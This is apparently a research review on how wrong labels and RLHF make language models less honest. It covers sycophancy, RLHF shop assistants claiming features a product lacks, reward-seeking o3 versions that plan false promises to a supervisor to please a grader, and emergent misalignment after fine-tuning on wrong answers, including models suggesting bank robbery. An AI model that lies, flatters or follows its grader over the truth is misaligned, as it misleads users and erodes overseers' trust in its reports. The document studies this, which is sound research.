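For programming, selection alone could produce the whole effect. A program that handles simple inputs but fails on complicated ones earns full reward, so training makes such programs more common whether or not the model represents them as faulty. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to predict people's tests, but a program built for simple cases would pass most simple tests even if the model had not learned to predict them.

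### Claims compared with estimated beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, came closer to comparing what a model asserts with what it believes. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. In the main experiment, an assistant in a simulated shop helps a customer choose between three products. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant also has a list of features.

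The customer asks for a particular feature. The researchers took the cheapest product and varied what the assistant's list gave for it: the product had the feature, it lacked the feature, or the list left the matter open. They compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. These are the shares of replies in which Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature:

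| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the bottom row, the reply contradicted a fact given in the prompt. Correct denials in that condition fell from 61.9% to 25.8%. Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way, with false claims rising from 18.8% to 70.9%. This looks much more like a model stating what it believes is false than anything in the reading task does.

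The middle row shows a different fault, because the assistant had no information to contradict. One customer wanted an OLED television, and the list did not specify the screen type of two models. Before RLHF, the assistant replied that the type was unspecified. Afterwards, it suggested that those two could offer the deeper blacks and more vivid colours associated with OLED. Positive claims rose a little more in the middle row than in the bottom one, so contrary information reduced the increase only slightly.

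The researchers also computed what they call the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true, *p*, and its explicit claim, *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". It can be written as

r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

where μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the spread of its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they are unrelated.

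To estimate *p*, the researchers asked the model about the statement in a multiple-choice question and read the probability of the first token of its answer. To find *y*, they had another language model classify what the assistant had told the customer. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The estimated beliefs still reflected the facts fairly well, and positive claims increased most where the estimated belief was low. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth more than it had become confused about it.

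### What the index can miss

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the last two false, *r* is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it also calls the third true, the index rises to 0.27, even though it still believes every statement it calls true more than the one it calls false. It has only lowered its threshold for saying "true". If it instead calls only the third statement false, the index is 0.63, because it now affirms the statement it believes least. A higher index can therefore come from a lower threshold as well as from indifference to the truth. For a model that says "true" every time, the index is undefined because the claims don't vary.

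The index also doesn't show the direction of the correlation. A model that always states the opposite of what it believes scores 0, the same as a perfectly honest one, so anyone using the index has to check the sign of *r* as well.

RLHF could have shifted the estimate of the model's belief along with its claims. In the shop setting, that estimate mostly measures whether the model can read a fact from its prompt. A model trained on a wrong factual label has to contradict something it learned in pretraining, which may be easier or harder than contradicting a fact in the prompt.

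A second test shows how the choice of questions can inflate the index. On a set of 2,400 advice scenarios, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, almost the maximum. But the researchers computed the index only on scenarios with unfavourable facts, where a well-informed model's beliefs should all be low. When beliefs hardly vary, their correlation with anything else tends to be weak, which raises the index. The paper also reports correlations of −0.48 and −0.13 for the two models, which do not match these scores unless each decimal point is one place off. The figures from the shop are better evidence, especially the counts of false claims, which don't depend on the index.

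The researchers also looked for paltering, which the counts leave out. Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by praising a fund's past returns and omitting its risks. Paltering in the shop rose by 57.8 percentage points after RLHF, and its estimated harm to customers' choices nearly doubled. A model that palters states only things it believes, so it would pass an honesty test that compares each claim with the model's beliefs.

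### Raters who prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear. In the human preference data they analysed, raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user over a correct one. Training assistants with those reward models sometimes made their replies less truthful.

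Ratings may strengthen this habit, but they can't be its only source. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured it in 13 versions of open models, from the original pretrained models to the released chatbots. The original models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did so more often, including versions that had only learned from example replies and had not yet been trained on preferences.

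Agreeing with a user can be honest, because a model might treat the user's objection as evidence and change its mind. If that were the whole explanation, a model should give up answers it is confident in less often than answers it doubts. Yao and colleagues found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up both kinds about equally often. This suggests deference, though it does not show what the models believed afterwards.

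A model's replies alone may not show which form of sycophancy is present. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed forms in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the replies identified the form 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Part of that separation may reflect differences between the situations. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, note that researchers have measured sycophancy in five ways without testing whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

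### Models that follow the grader

A model can learn both persuasion and deference without representing the person or system that scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied models that do represent their grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model acts just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

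The Apollo Research and OpenAI researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or company leaders prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies do what they believe the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the other party's. The researchers had to give the two parties opposite preferences because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference assumed that the others shared it.

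The first tests used style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little.

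Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. In one transcript, the late version recalled that company leaders would treat a lie as a failure, reasoned that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and planned its false promise before making it. This transcript is much clearer evidence than the arguments in the reading task that the model said something it believed was false, although the researchers chose it as a striking example.

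The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty had the main effect on that version, making it keep its word. Whether a model behaves honestly in a test could therefore depend on what it thinks the test rewards.

The experiment followed one training run of one model on mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some of them. Models with safety training might behave differently. But newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during Claude Fable 5's training, and that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward.

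None of these graders had false beliefs about the world, so extending these results to wrong factual labels is an inference. A reward-seeking model that knows the 10% claim is false, but believes its grader accepts it, should state the claim. It should also correct the claim for a grader it believes is better informed. We would have no reason to expect that change from a model that had only learned a list of wrong answers.

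Researchers could test this with the same method, using documents in which graders and users disagree about which statements are true. They would need to measure the model's own belief before and after, because a document reporting that expert graders mark the 10% claim "true" is also evidence for the claim. A model might repeat the claim afterwards because the documents had convinced it.

### Why varied training may favour following the grader

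Several recent works treat a model's habits as traits that spread or die out during reinforcement learning, as inherited traits do in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which selection changes how common a trait is in proportion to its covariance with reward. If a share *s* of replies shows the trait, the covariance is

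s(1 − s)(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the average reward of replies with the trait and r₀ is the average of those without it. In the paper's simulations, traits correlated with reward became more common although the reward never referred to them. A trait that no reply showed could not spread.

Suppose a mistaken rater gives 1 to replies that repeat the 10% claim and 0 to replies that correct it. If the model repeats the claim in 3% of its replies, the covariance in the formula is 0.03 × 0.97 × 1, or about 0.03. If it repeats the claim in half of them, the covariance is 0.25, and the habit spreads about nine times as fast. (Some algorithms divide by the spread of the rewards, which reduces this to about three times.) A confident model therefore picks up a falsehood slowly from ratings but quickly from a wrong label.

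*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports practical support for this approach. A related equation, fitted to a single training run, predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. The best forecasts of changes in behaviour combined how common a behaviour was at the start with how much the reward favoured it.

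Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, presents a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking can similarly become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is varied enough.

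Suppose training covers 100 subjects equally, and a different trick raises the score in each. Each trick earns reward in only 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader wants earns reward in all of it. With more subjects, each trick earns reward in a smaller share of the training, but the general habit still earns it throughout.

For factual questions, though, telling the truth also works across subjects, and following the grader earns more reward only where the grader is wrong. Varied training should therefore favour both strategies over narrow tricks. This too is an inference, since neither model of training deals with factual errors. It suggests that truthfulness depends less on how varied the training is than on how often and how predictably the grader is wrong.

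## Fine-tuning on incorrect answers and the spread to other behaviour

Training on wrong answers can also change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the reply didn't mention. According to a follow-up study, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, all on subjects far from programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

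Later experiments trained models on wrong answers. This is closer to the problem of wrong labels than training on insecure code, which is harmful but isn't a false answer to a question.

### Wrong answers in eight subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set.

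They tested each copy on 44 unrelated prompts, such as one asking what it would do if it ruled the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers produced misalignment whatever the subject, and training on correct answers did not. One copy trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

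Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The scoring may explain some of the difference, because absurd answers did not count as misaligned and the models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Still, errors don't have to be obvious to cause misalignment, and few of the errors that real supervisors make are obvious.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for insecure code and for inaccurate answers about health, law and cars. A reward is a single number, so the model could not have copied a malicious tone from example answers. Versions without safety training became much more misaligned than versions with it, although safety training had made little difference in the fine-tuning experiments. The researchers say weak supervision is one way this could happen in practice, since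 a supervisor who can't recognise a wrong solution may reward it.

The team used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the models. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. From 2.1 million features, the team picked the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. In these experiments, how much the feature's activity increased during fine-tuning also distinguished all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones.

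Training on a little correct data reversed most of the misalignment. The researchers trained a model misaligned by insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though the subject was different. On a wider set of tests, however, some of the bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. Dubiński and colleagues also found that some misalignment remained in GPT-4o after training on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in normal conversation, but the rate was ten times higher, at 0.41%, when it was instructed to format its answers as Python code.

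### Other models and other datasets

Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. They found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues report that a model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

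Other papers have found the same result on the same data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models, and every one became misaligned after training on each of the three kinds of advice, including a model whose pretraining was meant to make it better behaved. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score on the MASK benchmark by ten points. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) also measures honesty after this type of training. But all this advice could hurt someone who followed it, so these experiments can't show whether a model would react the same way to answers that are merely false.

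Chen, Arditi and colleagues came closer in *Persona Vectors* (2025), where the datasets included mistaken solutions to mathematics problems and answers with invented facts. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers find one by subtracting the model's average activity without the trait from its average activity with it, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. They can then measure how far fine-tuning moves a model towards traits such as harmful intent ("evil"), flattery or fabrication. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report that training on the mistaken mathematics raised models' tendency towards evil, and that shifts along these vectors in general closely tracked the traits models showed in their answers.

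A larger test gives a less dramatic picture of the same data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, including several from Chen and from Wang. They compared each model before and after training on about 400 prompts for each of eight behaviours. For a behaviour that a model showed at a rate *r* before training and *r′* afterwards, they calculated

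shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that the model now shows the behaviour every time.

Averaged over the eight models, training on the mistaken mathematics produced no misaligned answers to Betley's original eight questions. Training on Chen's invented facts raised the rate of misaligned answers to 8%, and training on flattering replies raised it to 17%. The mistaken mathematics did produce an average shift of 0.31 in deception, which the researchers tested by pressing a model to deny a fact that it knew or that the prompt had supplied. The models already denied such facts in 46 to 70% of cases. For a model that started at 60%, a shift of 0.31 would mean a rise to about 72%. The deception figures are among the less reliable ones, because the two AI judges agreed with a human labeller less often on deception than on most of the other behaviours.

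The average shift over all behaviours and datasets also varied widely between models, from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with Gemma 4 31B at 0.079. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the researchers suggest that their fine-tuning method, which adjusts only selected parts of a model, left much of it unchanged. They also trained all the models quite gently. Fine-tuning on insecure code, which had caused the original effect in GPT-4o, produced no misaligned answers to Betley's questions in this study.

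### Why the behaviour spreads

One explanation is that the model learns to play a character. Text on the internet comes from careless, sarcastic and malicious people as well as helpful ones, and a model learns to imitate them all during pretraining. Some of these characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give wrong answers, so strengthening one of them lowers the loss and also brings out that character's other habits. Alternatively, the model may learn a general habit of giving wrong answers, without any ill will. Or it may have become less competent, in which case its bad answers are only mistakes.

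Lost competence explains the least about why the training affects other behaviour. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good replies. On the four behaviours where a weaker model might also score worse (fabrication, flattery, deception and discrimination), the average shift was 0.26 after bad replies and −0.02 after good ones, although the two groups' scores on tests of ability differed by only 1.5 percentage points. The quick reversal in Wang's experiment is further evidence against lost competence, since 140 examples of secure code could hardly restore lost knowledge about everything else. Lost competence may still partly explain the result for Ministral, which had the largest shift and lost 6.7 points on the ability tests.

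The explanation that the models learned a habit of giving wrong answers has more support. Betley's misaligned models scored only 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which was lower than the original model's score. Domingues's experiment also seems to fit, because training on mistaken mathematics made models deny more facts without making them openly malicious. But such a habit doesn't easily explain answers about what to do as ruler of the world, since that question has no correct answer, or suggestions to rob a bank, which an incompetent or contrary adviser has no particular reason to make.

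Wang and colleagues found signs that false answers and malice can occur separately. When they strengthened the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, the model recommended more illegal actions but did not make more factual errors. Strengthening a feature linked to sarcasm did increase factual errors. Different training sets may strengthen these features in different proportions, so fine-tuning could produce both a habit of giving false answers and a malicious character.

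The best evidence for the character explanation comes from one of Betley's control experiments, which kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. GPT-4o trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. If the misalignment came from lost competence or a habit of writing bad code, the same replies should have caused it here too. The new requests changed only what the replies implied about whoever wrote them.

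Reasoning models also provide some direct evidence. After Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar persona features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. Perhaps the assistant has to be trained to speak as a villain in its own replies.

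A model that becomes harmful after fine-tuning doesn't always adopt a consistent villain persona. It may behave harmfully only in some situations, or may not describe itself as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data. Among the versions that behaved harmfully, some called themselves misaligned and others still identified as aligned AI systems.

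Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread depends mostly on similarity to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far 822 test prompts were from the training examples in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to the more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Changing the format but not the content, by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average.

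Li and colleagues also tested whether one internal direction controls misalignment in general. After training on medical advice, one model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

A model can learn a character that appears only in some settings, so these results count only against a villainous character that appears in every reply. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated Betley's teaching experiment with GPT-4.1, the model behaved well on ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question came with a note about preparing materials for a class, which resembled the training prompts. With GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%. The stated teaching purpose had therefore confined the behaviour in GPT-4.1 to prompts like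 those in training, without removing it. A character tied to certain contexts seems to fit more of the evidence than any of the simpler explanations.

### Answers that are false but harmless

A supervisor's honest mistakes rarely resemble dangerous medical advice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore trained models on wrong answers that would do little harm, using mathematics word problems, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They first had a model answer each question with one natural-looking mistake. Then they had it rewrite the answer three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model scored all the answers for wrongness, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. These examples come from one of the smaller models they used:

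| Level | A problem whose answer is 108 | Where is the Eiffel Tower? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least wrong) | Correct working, then gives 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | Misreads a quantity and gives 324 | London |
| 5 (most wrong) | Contradictory working, then gives 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

Qwen3.6 27B was fine-tuned separately on each level of wrongness. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to more than 60% at the worst. The other subjects showed a similar pattern. Within each subject, the less the original model had believed the training answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became, with correlations above 0.8 on Betley's questions. Scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, and the size of the fall did not follow the level of wrongness.

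So answers don't have to be dangerous to cause the effect. The experiment also makes it harder to use Domingues's result for Qwen3.8 to dismiss the danger in newer models, because it used Qwen3.6, an earlier model from the same series. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) five times as high as Domingues's, which may account for some of the difference in results.

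Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from the conflict between what the model states and what it still believes. If they are right, label errors that the model can detect are worrying training data, because the model knows they are wrong. But in this experiment, the answers the model disbelieved more were also stranger. Nobody sincerely thinks that the Eiffel Tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico, so an answer like that suggests a joker or a liar. The character explanation therefore also predicts more misalignment at the higher levels.

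Villegas-Suarez's experiment with false news events, such as Britain voting to stay in the European Union, separated the two somewhat better. Besides the answers written as if the event had happened, the researchers had a model write a second set under instructions to answer incorrectly and never admit it. They deleted the instructions before training, leaving two sets of answers that made the same false claim. On Betley's questions, training on the second set caused more misalignment for all 12 facts, though for some the difference was very small.

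Among the models trained on those answers, misalignment was higher where more of the original belief had survived (a correlation of 0.96), which supports the conflict explanation. But the deleted instructions may have left traces in the wording. When the researchers compared the two sets using persona vectors, the deliberately incorrect answers scored higher on flattery for all seven facts they checked. The model may have detected signs that the author was lying on purpose, so the character explanation could still apply. An honest supervisor's labels shouldn't contain such signs.

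Ordinary safety filters would not catch data like this. Two AI screening tools flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any of the false-fact datasets, compared with at least 75% of the bad medical and financial advice. These tools screen for harmful content, which a false statement about a referendum does not contain.

### When most of the answers are right

Every answer was wrong in all five levels of the harmless data. In MMLU, by comparison, about 1.4% of questions have the wrong answer marked as correct when the right one is among the options. A simplified calculation shows why this difference should matter a great deal if the character explanation is correct.

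Suppose a model can imitate either a careful expert, who gets 2% of answers wrong, or a saboteur, who gets 90% wrong. The saboteur is 45 times as likely as the expert to give a wrong answer (0.90 / 0.02), and the expert is 9.8 times as likely as the saboteur to give a right one (0.98 / 0.10). If every training answer is wrong, three answers are enough to favour the saboteur by about 91,000 to 1. If 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the 940 right answers outweigh them and the expert fits far better. With these made-up error rates, the saboteur fits better only when more than about 37% of the answers are wrong. Fine-tuning favours whatever makes the training answers more probable, though it doesn't literally carry out this calculation.

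Measured thresholds fall in roughly the same range, although they vary. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in a fixed total of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for programming it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure code. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was bad advice of Turner's three kinds and half was ordinary chat. Five of the six resulting models showed negligible misalignment, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

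Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on datasets with 10 to 90% correct answers in finance, health, law and programming. They warn in their conclusion that even 10% incorrect data sharply reduces safety. But they report in their results section that 10 to 25% incorrect data had no significant effect on moral alignment, and their graph shows noticeable effects only above 75%, with none for programming. Their measurements therefore fit the other studies better than their warning does.

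In Wang's mixtures, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers. This could be an early sign of a problem that the test questions were too crude to detect, or a harmless change that would never affect behaviour.

There is better evidence that dilution can hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and tested the models twice, once with Betley's plain questions and once with a prompt that made them format their answers as Python code. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

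| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Plain questions | Answers formatted as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained in the code format even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. In another experiment, the training set consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

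In both experiments, something in the prompt showed which examples were bad. A character who is helpful except about fish fits the recipes better than a consistent helper or a consistent poisoner. This may also explain why Wang's programming mixture caused misalignment on plain questions with 75% insecure code, while Dubiński's did not with 90%. Wang mixed insecure code with secure code, so the model could not tell them apart from the prompts. Dubiński's good examples were ordinary conversations, so a request for code marked a bad example. The two teams also used different scoring rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

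Wrong labels scattered through a dataset resemble Wang's mixture more closely, since correct labels on similar questions surround them. Going by these thresholds, the error rates in ordinary answer keys should be too low to cause broad misalignment. Clustered errors could be different. If most of the labels in one subject were wrong, the subject could act as a signal, as fish did, and standard tests would probably miss the problem unless they included questions on that subject. MMLU's virology section, where a third of the keys are wrong, comes uncomfortably close to that level.

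### What common misconceptions might do

In these experiments, models wrote the false answers on request, so none of the answers were mistakes that people had made sincerely. The answers were also usually fluent sentences, while a supervisor's label may be only the word "true". Li's results on format suggest that training on bare labels would affect ordinary conversation less, because such labels look so different from conversation, but none of these studies tested this.

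The rival explanations differ most clearly in what they predict about training on misconceptions. A strong model firmly disbelieves the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. If misalignment comes from stating what the model disbelieves, training on enough such labels should cause it. If misalignment comes from the character that the labels imply, these labels should be fairly safe, because the sort of person who accepts the claim is an ordinary teacher rather than a villain. The result would then be supervisor imitation, in which the model states more falsehoods but has no reason to recommend robbing a bank.

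Two results slightly favour the milder outcome. Vetter's human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even though they were about villains. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written text and found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned models had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Neither dataset consisted of mistaken answers to factual questions, so this is weak evidence. A better test would compare common misconceptions with unusual falsehoods that the model disbelieves just as strongly, written in the same style and mixed with the same number of correct answers.

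## How many wrong answers it takes to reduce honesty

In most experiments on emergent misalignment, the training data was entirely or largely wrong, but real supervisors usually get only a few percent of questions wrong. At MMLU's rate of wrong answer keys, about 1.4%, a training set of 6,000 questions would contain 84 wrong labels. Wang and colleagues first saw mild misalignment when 1,500 of their 6,000 health answers were wrong. If honesty also suffers only when a large share of the labels is wrong, ordinary label errors might teach a model some falsehoods without making it more willing to lie. But if a few percent is enough, almost every training set contains enough errors to make a model less honest.

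Those experiments mostly counted harmful answers. Honesty needs a separate test, because a model that never recommends a crime may still tell a customer something it believes is false.

### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark for this purpose. It has 1,500 test cases, each about a proposition with more than one possible value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

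1. Ask the model about the proposition in neutral terms, several times, to establish its belief.
2. In a separate conversation, put the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some other goal.
3. Have another language model record which value each answer commits to, and compare the two. A mismatch counts as a lie. If the model avoids committing itself, or has no consistent belief, the case does not count as a lie.

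The poverty rate was in fact 11.4%. Suppose the second step casts the model as press officer for a politician who wants poverty to look rare. There are four possible results:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

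Whether a model is honest depends only on the first two columns, so we can judge it without knowing the true rate. The model in the third row would fail a test of truthfulness because it is sincerely mistaken, while the model in the fourth would pass by stating a truth it doesn't believe.

The automated verdicts agreed with the researchers' own in 86% of 150 cases. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers matched the verdicts 84% of the time.

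The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so it also depends on how often a model evades the question. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 23.5% of cases and was openly honest in 18.8%. In the other 57.7%, it evaded the question or had no clear belief. If fine-tuning made it commit to an answer in half of those cases, with the same ratio of lies to honest answers, its lying rate would rise to about 40% and its honesty score would fall by 16 points, even though it would be no more likely to lie when it answered.

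### Small amounts of bad medical advice

The lowest share of wrong answers that researchers have linked to dishonesty is 1%. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Xuhao Hu and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory first trained small open models only on wrong answers and compared them with copies trained on correct answers in the same subject. In one example, a parent asked about a child's possible severe allergic reaction, and the subtly wrong answer advised watching the child at home for several hours.

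The clearest results came from finance and law, on MASK cases where the prompt supplies the relevant fact. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49% for honesty after fine-tuning on correct financial advice, 21% after subtly wrong advice and 15% after severely wrong advice. Two Qwen models showed similar drops. The comparison models were trained on the same subject, so neither the subject nor fine-tuning in general can explain the difference.

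Other parts of the benchmark gave less consistent results. Training on bad medical advice raised Qwen2.5 7B's honesty score on requests for disinformation from 86% to 98%. Training on correct answers in any of three subjects lowered the same model's score on questions about statistics from 50% to 15% or less.

To test small doses, Hu and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary examples of following instructions and added bad medical advice. At the 1% level this meant about 100 bad answers. Qwen2.5 7B's honesty score on supplied facts fell by a quarter compared with the original model, and by more than 30% compared with a control trained only on the ordinary examples. These are Llama 3.1 8B's honesty scores:

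| Training | Supplied facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.8% | 48.0% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary examples only | 62.8% | 42.4% | 29.2% |
| 1% bad advice | 50.4% | 28.8% | 29.2% |
| 5% bad advice | 44.2% | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| 20% bad advice | 33.9% | 27.2% | 15.6% |

After the 1% dose, Llama scored slightly higher on supplied facts than the original model but 12 points lower than the control. The control is the fairer comparison because it isolates the effect of the bad advice. But training on the ordinary examples alone had raised this score by 15 points and lowered the statistics score by 42, so the control's score may not be very stable. If another training run had given the control a score of 55%, most of the apparent effect of the 1% dose would disappear. The evidence is stronger at the 20% dose, where all three scores are well below the control's.

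A second test, DeceptionBench, measures how often a model's reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer contradicts it. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% for the control, 21.1% with 5% bad advice and 23.5% with 20%. Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% for the control to 26.3% with 20% bad advice. But when the ordinary examples came from a different dataset, Qwen's rate was 25.2% for the control and 25.4% with 20%. DeceptionBench therefore gives little support for a low threshold.

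Lost ability can't explain the lower honesty scores, because the models did about as well as the controls on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. But there was no control mixture with 100 correct medical answers or 100 false but harmless ones, so the drop at 1% could have come from the advice being dangerous rather than false.

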